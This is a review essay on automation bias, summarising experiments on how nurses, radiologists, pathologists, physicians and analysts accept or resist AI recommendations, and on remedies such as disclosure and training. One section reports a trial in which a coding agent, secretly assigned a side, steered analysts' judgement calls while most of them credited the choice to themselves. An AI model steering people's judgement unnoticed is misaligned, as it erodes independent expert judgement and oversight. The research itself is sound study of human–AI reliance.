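The most serious objection is that the added errors can harm people. A hospital that chose a less accurate diagnostic system to keep its doctors attentive would expose patients to wrong recommendations that it could have prevented. It would find this choice hard to defend to a patient whose doctor accepted one. If the hospital told its doctors, they might reasonably ask for the more accurate system. Otherwise, they would rely on the system without knowing that the hospital had deliberately chosen a less accurate one.

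Extra checking also takes time. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. Even if the one-point difference in accuracy were real, each additional correct decision would have taken about 19 more minutes of work.

An organisation that wants people to think for themselves can withhold advice instead of making it worse. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having the AI judge the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. The combined system was right 74.9 percent of the time when people saw the AI's estimates for their statements, and 74.7 percent when they didn't.

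## Do expertise and high stakes protect people from wrong recommendations?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers with little to lose from a wrong answer. Professionals know more about their cases and have more reason to get them right. Experience seems to help people resist wrong recommendations, but experienced professionals still accept many of them. There is less evidence on whether high stakes help, partly because researchers can't ethically give bad advice to someone who is treating a real patient.

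### Nurses and a misleading early warning

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and judged whether the patient was heading for an emergency. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. They could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition.

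Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

Performance could fall by more than 100 percent because the researchers measured it using ratings of concern rather than a count of right answers. Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale that went up to 10, and they did better the more concern they showed for emergency patients and the less they showed for the others. One simple way to score this is to subtract the average concern for non-emergencies from the average for emergencies. Suppose that, without AI, people rate emergencies 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 6.4. A 100 percent decline closes it, so people no longer distinguish the two groups, and a 120 percent decline means they worry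 slightly more about non-emergency patients. This fits the researchers' report that nurses given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Morey and colleagues argue that hospitals should test a tool separately on cases where its output is strong, mediocre and poor, because an average can hide the poor cases. Suppose good predictions improve performance by 60 percent and misleading ones worsen it by 108 percent. If 1 prediction in 20 is misleading, average performance still rises by about 52 percent, and a hospital that looked only at the average would not see that performance worsened for the 5 percent of patients with misleading predictions. Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal the problem either. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists the team's two minimum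 requirements, which are to test people and AI together and to test them over the full range of AI performance.

The losses were larger than the gains partly because the AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. On those cases, the nurses' performance had little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. Their skill did not protect them from the wrong predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that they didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and the researchers do not think this was due to lack of effort.

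*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that performance collapsed when the prediction was bad, even if the annotations on the screen did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar. In the Mars landing study, by contrast, people who saw more of the background accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

The experiment provides less evidence about expertise than its clinical setting suggests. Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how much experience helps. The cases also came from past patients, so participants' decisions could not harm anyone.

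### How much should experience help?

The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much expertise could protect people. Suppose a recommender answers only yes or no, is right 90 percent of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the person's. Assume also that the person weighs its advice ideally against their own evidence.

| Person's unaided accuracy | Share of the recommender's errors the person overrules | Team accuracy |
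|---|---|---|
| 69% | 5% | 90% |
| 77% | 24% | 91% |
| 89% | 64% | 95% |
| 93% | 78% | 97% |

In every row, the person overrules fewer than 2 percent of the correct recommendations. A novice should nearly always follow this recommender, and an expert should catch most of its errors. Accepting a wrong recommendation may therefore be sensible for a novice, but it is more often a mistake for an expert. Real experts will do worse than the table suggests if they tend to make errors on the same cases as the recommender.

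In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
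|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

With 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, these rates imply overall accuracy of about 62 percent for the inexperienced group and 71 percent for the very experienced group. Copying every suggestion would have given 70 percent. If only 5 percent of suggestions were wrong and the rates stayed the same, the gap between the two groups would shrink from about nine percentage points to about three. A more reliable system would therefore make the difference between a hospital's junior and senior readers harder to notice until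 the system failed.

Experts can also lose more accuracy than less skilled people when an aid is wrong. The Transmitter describes an older mammography study in which 50 professionals read cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. An aid that overlooks a faint tumour may falsely reassure a skilled reader who would have found it, while a weaker reader would have missed it anyway. But this evidence comes from only six people. If the researchers selected them for doing well on the same cases without the aid, some of the decline would have happened anyway, because top scorers tend to do less well the second time.

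### Pathologists, with and without a countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working cell detector, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown.

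A sample needs at least 25 percent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted a judgement as correct if it put the sample on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI help (7 percent), someone who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, someone who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's right answer.

By this measure, the changes towards the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error of the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This can happen because the measure counts a small slip near the 25 percent line as an error but doesn't count a large improvement far from the line as a correction.

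The 7 percent figure understates overreliance because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. This error could happen only when a pathologist was right without the AI and the AI was wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often that occurred. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and the pathologists had been right in 80 percent of those, they had 112 opportunities to switch to a wrong answer and did so in about a third of them. The researchers note that 7 percent is within the 6 to 11 percent range found in earlier medical studies, but those figures may have the same problem.

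However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely, and a pathologist who answers 27 percent one day might answer 23 percent two weeks later without any advice. The researchers did not have anyone repeat the task unaided, so they could not measure how often this happens.

The same gap affects the researchers' estimate of how heavily people relied on the AI. In people's final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The researchers describe this as an anchoring bias, a pull towards a number one has just seen. But a second unaided estimate would also correlate with the AI's, because both track the true percentage. The researchers also acknowledge, when they discuss rational use of advice, that a weight near one half is close to ideal if the two sources are independent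 and about equally good.

People switched from right to wrong equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements each. In these cases, the average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had less time is better (p = 0.017), though the measure also counts movement that the AI did not cause.

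Rosbach and colleagues cite two other studies of time pressure with conflicting results. When time was short, people relied more on automation in one study and less in the other. A countdown may also be a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from a backlog of cases.

More experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the statistical model's estimate for people with more than 15 years of experience is about 0.18 lower than for those with less than five, a group with only two participants. Relying less on an AI is not the same as being protected from its errors, because someone who moves less towards every estimate also gains less from the good ones. The researchers do not report whether experienced pathologists were better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

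### Physicians who had the evidence in front of them

The pathologists got no feedback on their estimates. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would discover that an AI was wrong when they got immediate feedback on every case.

Vinas and colleagues used an online research platform to recruit people who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from 223 of them in two experiments. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define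 the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
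| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels would have hurt patients. At these treatment rates, about 10 more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients went without a drug that works, so about five fewer would have recovered.

The labels also produced some of the evidence that seemed to confirm them. Because physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 percent of that group recovered, compared with 48 percent of the other. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone. On average, about 19 of 27 treated patients recovered in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 of 17 in the other, or about 70 percent in each. But numbers this small are also compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points, so keeping some belief in the labels was not unreasonable.

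The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. They treated about 35 of the 60 patients on average, and the recovery rate was 70 percent with or without the drug. This was enough evidence to rule out a benefit much larger than 25 percentage points, and overall recovery no longer differed between the labelled groups. Yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

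Part of that error may come from how physicians interpreted the question. In both experiments, ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have reported how often patients got better on the drug, as people might in everyday speech, instead of how much the drug improved their chances. But this can't explain the gap between the two groups, which must have come from the labels.

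Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users, so a medical career apparently gave little protection. However, they didn't test both groups in one experiment, and because the disease was invented, the doctors couldn't use most of their expertise, such as recalling similar patients or judging whether the drug's mechanism made sense. The researchers accept that deferring to the system may have been appropriate for a disease the doctors didn't know, but they argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the effectiveness ratings. Neither participants' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability had a significant effect on their treatment decisions.

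### Experts who used advice well

Experts do better when they have real knowledge of the case. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi and colleagues had 21 endoscopists diagnose lesions in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without an AI's opinion. The AI's opinion multiplied the odds that they gave its diagnosis by about 3.5 when it was right and about 1.9 when it was wrong. A doctor evenly torn between two diagnoses would therefore choose the AI's answer 78 percent of the time when it was right and 65 percent of the time when it was wrong.

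The endoscopists seemed to weigh their own confidence in each case against how dependable the AI looked, and with its advice they performed better than either they or the AI did alone. They were still more likely to give a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice. People benefit from a recommender if they gain more from its good advice than they lose from its bad advice, as the endoscopists did.

Experts' caution may also reduce how much work they finish. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science completed a company's hiring assessment with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and completed less of it as a result. With only 20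 participants, the study is more useful for understanding how experts check an agent than for measuring how often they succeed.

The difference between the endoscopists and the physicians in the invented-disease study suggests that having independent evidence about the case matters more than a professional title. The intensive-care study complicates this explanation, because its participants handled some cases well alone but no longer did so when a misleading prediction appeared beside the data. The nursing students in that study may have held their own opinions less firmly than the practising endoscopists did. The interface may also have mattered, since it made the prediction much more prominent than anything else on the screen.

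### Imagined, paid and real stakes

Higher stakes should make people check more. In Schuler's model, if checking is a quarter as bad as either kind of error, it is worthwhile when between 25 and 75 percent of alarms are true. If both errors become ten times as bad and checking stays the same, that range widens to between 2.5 and 97.5 percent. But raising the stakes equally for both errors doesn't change which answer the existing evidence favours, so it helps only if people can find more evidence or look harder at what they have.

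Researchers have usually asked people to imagine the stakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues encouraged participants in a simulated drone mission to treat the task as real and to avoid killing innocent people. Participants identified targets as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, participants still usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell substantially.

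Random advice can make someone who has a decent idea of the answer much less accurate. A person who starts out right 70 percent of the time and gives way in six of every ten disagreements ends up right 58 percent of the time. Some deference was understandable in the study by Holbrook and colleagues, because participants were judging fleeting images under great uncertainty and did not know that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues showed that imagining grave consequences doesn't prevent deference. They did not compare grave consequences with trivial ones, so they could not show whether the seriousness of the task made people more or less deferential.

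In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowd workers to spot fake reviews with an AI's help and varied how much of a potential bonus they stood to lose. Participants with more at stake used the advice more appropriately and were better at discounting it when the AI performed poorly. However, in a revised version of the paper, which also covers time limits and several kinds of explanation, the researchers report that some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of advice and others made it worse. Stakes of 10 cents also helped a little in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

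Losing a bonus is still very different from harming a patient. A participant who makes a mistake loses a small amount of their own money soon afterward. In medicine, the harm falls on someone else, may not be discovered for months, and may lead to an investigation. Clinicians also often face these stakes under heavy workloads, when they are tired and interrupted and it is difficult to check a recommendation.

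The Copenhagen dispatchers handled real emergencies, and they sometimes passed over correct warnings. This was the opposite of the error in the drone simulation, and the dispatchers made it while using a system whose warnings were usually false. The trial didn't test how they would have responded to a system that was nearly always right, or whether they would have followed it more if the stakes had been lower. Testing how stakes affect overreliance in this setting would require varying the consequences of real emergencies, so the best available evidence comes from experiments in which people could earn small bonuses.

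### Decisions without an answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, but much expert work consists of choices where two competent people could reasonably disagree. The AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial on such choices and summarises it in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

Fifty professional analysts estimated the effect of an advice programme for farms run by a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that the researchers studied:

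- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms after adjusting for their levels, or to compare how much they changed over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally;
- whether to recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

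For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time on the first four decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Because a coin flip determined the agent's side, it would have matched an uninfluenced analyst's choice half the time. The 86 percent rate therefore implies that the agent changed the analyst's choice in about 72 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If the four decisions were independent, about 55 percent of analysts would have sided with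 the agent on all of them.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its assigned side shifted the analysts' choice by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips that assigned the agent's side in the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism is plausible, because the measure and method an analyst accepts determine the resulting number, and the recommendation follows from that number. A supervisor who checked only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

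The analysts' expertise didn't clearly protect them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Analysts who had already taken a side were also influenced, and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

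The analysts' own accounts also revealed little of the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The Transmitter describes a similar result, in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as it influenced students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

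When neither option is incorrect, reliability is undefined, so people can't learn it. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that overreliance has no meaning in this situation either. The learning models described earlier all require an outcome after each case, and here there is never one. Even if the cooperative expanded the programme and its harvests grew, that would not prove that yield per hectare was the right measure.

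People without feedback can sometimes judge a recommender by how often it agrees with them, but that clue is also misleading here. When a recommender changes people's minds, they end up agreeing with it, so it appears more reliable the more it influences them.

The analysts did have good evidence about the agent's other abilities. According to IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Someone who watches an agent write sound code for an hour may reasonably trust its code. They may then also trust its preferences about how to weight farms, even though good code isn't evidence that those preferences are sound.

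It is hard to call any individual analyst's choice a mistake, because both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and colleagues accept each other's good arguments every day. The trial can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded by a good argument from those who simply went along. The cooperative was also imaginary, so the analysts had less reason to insist on a view than they would with a client's money. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, though this is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

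The larger risk arises when many experts consult the same agent. Suppose 100 teams study the same question and would divide evenly between two methods without an agent. If they all use an agent that favours the first method, and follow it as often as these analysts did, 86 teams will choose that method. A reader who counted the studies would conclude that independent experts strongly agreed, when most of the agreement came from one model.

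## What helps people reject wrong recommendations and keep right ones?

An organisation can change how people use a recommender without changing the recommender. It can tell them how reliable the system is, explain its advice, show them the evidence, train them on its failures, or have them decide before they see the advice. Any of these could reduce overreliance just by making people suspicious of all advice, including correct advice.

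Researchers therefore need to know how often people follow right recommendations (A) and how often they follow wrong ones (W) to tell whether a remedy works. Suppose a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. People are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and if the recommender is right 90 percent of the time, team accuracy falls by 8 points. In 100 decisions, people lose nine correct answers by rejecting right recommendations and gain one by rejecting a wrong recommendation.

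The more reliable the recommender, the fewer correct recommendations people can reject before the losses outweigh the gain from rejecting wrong ones. The table shows the effect of a remedy that cuts W by 20 points.

| Recommender's reliability | Gain in team accuracy if A stays the same | Fall in A that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 points | 13.3 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 6.7 points |
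| 90% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

All errors have equal weight in these figures. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the same remedy is worth having with a 90 percent reliable recommender unless A falls by more than 22 points.

### Telling people how reliable the recommender is

Schuler describes a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands with a combat identification aid, which helps soldiers decide whether a target is a friend or an enemy. People worked with no aid, an aid that was 67 percent reliable or one that was 80 percent reliable, and the researchers told some of them the aid's predictive value. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but when it answered "unknown", the target could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. People who knew the predictive value relied on the aid more appropriately than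 those who didn't.

A soldier who knows the predictive value can judge how cautious to be about "unknown" targets in general, but not which of them are enemies. Disclosure should therefore help people follow a recommender at a more sensible overall rate without making them better at spotting its errors. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found roughly this among 70 people looking for mines in sonar images. When the system gave more false alarms, people who didn't know its false alarm rate became more willing to report a mine. People who knew the rate kept a steadier standard for reporting one, but were no better at telling mines from other objects.

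Which reliability figure people are given also matters. Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people tracked a moving target while an aid warned them of threats. One version of the aid was right 74 percent of the time overall, but 54 percent of the time when it raised an alarm and 92 percent when it did not. Each group of 20 received a different description of this aid. The table shows how each group behaved in the second half of the session.

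| What people knew | Nearly always accepted silence without checking | Nearly always checked silence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 265 |
| Predictive values | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 278 |
| Share of threats flagged and of safe cases cleared | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 256 |

People who knew the predictive values mostly stopped checking when the aid was silent, which was sensible because its silence was correct 92 percent of the time. Their higher scores came mainly from the tracking task, so they benefited largely from the time they saved by not checking.

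Disclosure made much less difference in Schuler's own experiment, which had 78 participants. Those who knew the predictive values adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who knew nothing, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed the aid without checking or how often they checked it. Everyone got feedback after each case and could learn the aid's reliability for themselves, so disclosure probably matters more for people who rarely find out whether the advice was right.

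People may also need help to understand the figures. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and 46 percent when given counts of patients. A hospital would do better to tell its staff that 45 of every 140 alarms are true than to give them a hit rate, a false alarm rate and a base rate.

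### Showing how confident the AI is in each case

A confidence score can help people choose which recommendations to doubt, provided the score is lower when the AI is wrong. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested such scores by asking 135 online workers to identify objects in 192 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories. For each image, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, answered again and then learned the correct answer. Each participant got advice from one of three AIs, which was either less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Half the participants saw only the AI's top answer, and the rest saw all 16 categories shaded by the AI's confidence in each.

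| AI | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With these changes, someone who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time would be right about 64 percent of the time with the worst AI and 73 percent with the best. With the best AI, people changed their answers less often but were right more often, which suggests they became better at choosing when to switch. With the worst AI, they switched more often and did worse. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that people were misled by this AI's confidence scores, which matched its real accuracy least well. They couldn't separate this effect from the effect of its low accuracy, because the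 same AI was worst on both.

Besides the AI's confidence, the display showed people its second and third choices. Each combination of AI and display had only 20 to 24 participants, and the analysis appears to treat every decision as independent, so the effects are less certain than the reported p values suggest. Still, the results fit the finding in *Beyond Accuracy* that people do better with an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation should check that its AI's confidence scores do this before displaying them.

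Seeing an aid's confidence score may not make people more wary of it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, average trust in the aid was 7.2 out of 10 among people who saw its confidence and 8.1 among those who didn't, but with only 42 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations seem to help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display showed which hazards, such as thunderstorms, went into the recommender's scores and how much each changed them. People with this display handled 94 percent of correct proposals properly, compared with 88 percent with the simpler display. The improvement came mainly with the recommender that was right 65 percent of the time, whose good advice people were otherwise more likely to mishandle.

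The fuller display didn't help people catch errors. When the recommender was 90 percent reliable, people rejected 65 percent of its wrong proposals with the fuller display and 67 percent with the simpler one. This may be partly because the recommender often erred by leaving out a hazard. The fuller display showed that error only as a missing symbol, which is harder to notice than a visible mistake.

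The gain in handling good advice may also be smaller than it looks. A response counted as correct only if the participant accepted the right vehicle and correctly stated whether the recommender's information was accurate. The fuller display made the second judgement easier, so some of the improvement could have come from that judgement.

In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern with an AI that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the 54 participants made 20 decisions at each reliability level (60, 75 and 90 percent). A third saw only the prediction, a third also saw the two factors that most influenced it, and the rest saw all of this plus a confidence score.

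Explanations made people follow the AI more only when it was 60 percent reliable, and the increase came from people accepting more right predictions. The researchers also report that people rejected fewer right predictions, but this is the same result, since people either accepted or rejected each of the 12 right predictions.

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong predictions. But each person saw only two wrong predictions at 90 percent reliability and five at 75 percent, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help people catch a fairly reliable AI's errors.

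Decisions were faster with more information in one experiment and slower in the other. In Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment, participants took 13.5 seconds over correct decisions with the fuller display and 18.0 with the simpler one, and they rated their workload slightly lower (53 out of 100, compared with 58). In the income experiment, people who saw the most information took longer than those who saw only the prediction. The vehicle display may have saved time because it did arithmetic that people would otherwise have had to do themselves, while the income display gave them more to read. Gegoff and colleagues credit their use of graphics instead of text, but that explanation is less likely because the income experiment used bar charts too.

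Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, gave people an aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but adding the explanation had little effect on their performance.

### Showing the evidence without a verdict

The most promising result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people saw the evidence an AI had found but not its conclusion. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right on 75.1 percent.

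The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and people were right more often. The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table shows how often people were right about those 280 sentences.

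| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Measured by agreement with the AI, the quotations raised A by 8 points and left W about the same or slightly lower. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised A further but also raised W, so people were no more accurate overall than without help. Search results alone made no significant difference, so people seem to have benefited from the AI's choice of quotations. In another version, the AI argued for both sides, which neither helped people when its verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong.

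The quotations may have done no harm because an AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, a possibility Jain and colleagues raise. This explanation would also fit the Mars landing study, where people who saw the weather accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

The benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

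Practice may also explain a good part of the study's main result, a two-point gain in accuracy when people were given quotations. In the combined system, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people settled the rest. The system was right 91.3 percent of the time when the people had quotations and 89.3 percent when they had no help. But those unaided votes came from the first round, when people had less experience. With unaided votes from the last round, the system was right 90.3 percent of the time.

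Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested AI assistance on questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 percent. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's top answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

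Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but people did no worse on average when the AI was wrong. The stronger sign of overreliance is that participants favoured the first answer on the screen even when the second was correct. Showing two answers therefore seems to have helped mostly by giving people the right answer, and little, if at all, by helping them catch a wrong one.

The researchers also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and refer those it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, although the science result comes from at most about 15 questions. Performance on deception did not improve. When asked to judge whether an AI giving gardening advice was behaving suspiciously, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, and nobody was asked about the suspicious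 behaviour.

Showing people evidence without a verdict suits tasks like fact-checking, where they can read a quotation and see whether it supports a claim. This is harder when a recommender combines hundreds of weak signals, as a credit model might, because no single signal would let a person check the result. People who read only the evidence the AI selects can also miss a fact it overlooked, whether or not they see its verdict.

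### Training people on failures

The students who diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from the aid if they had already seen the aid fail once. This suggests that training should include failures by the aid. In 2008, researchers at the same Berlin laboratory found that people who saw wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

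The kind of failure people experience in training seems to affect which failures they catch later. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to use a system that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. During training, some of them experienced faults that the alarm missed, while the others were only told that this could happen. Those who had experienced the missed faults later monitored the system more closely and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded. But they did not check its diagnoses more carefully, and they were no less likely to act on a wrong one.

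People apparently learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the diagnosis could fail too. The experiment had 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason to train people on each kind of error they will have to catch. For example, a radiologist who has practised finding tumours that the software missed may still accept a false alarm.

A well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The life-support results don't contradict this, since a few students who had seen a failure still accepted the next wrong diagnosis. Training can make such mistakes less common without eliminating them.

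Whether greater suspicion also makes people reject good advice probably depends on the task. In the life-support simulation, a complete check showed whether a diagnosis was right, so a more suspicious student mainly lost time. A more suspicious doctor who can't confirm by checking whether a recommendation is right may reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

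Making people commit to an answer before they see a recommendation prevents it from replacing their own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar rules in 2021, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. They call these rules cognitive forcing functions because the rules push people to think about a case before accepting an answer. The rules reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people most disliked the most effective versions.

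Giving an initial judgement does not by itself stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. Participants in the Mars landing study gave one on every trial and still accepted many wrong recommendations, as did people in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Initial judgements also take a lot of time, because the person has to work through every case in full, including the large majority that a good recommender gets right. An organisation that adopted a recommender to save staff time would lose most of that benefit.

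An easier approach is to ask people questions about the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks such as summarising product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The rest reviewed the draft without answering any questions.

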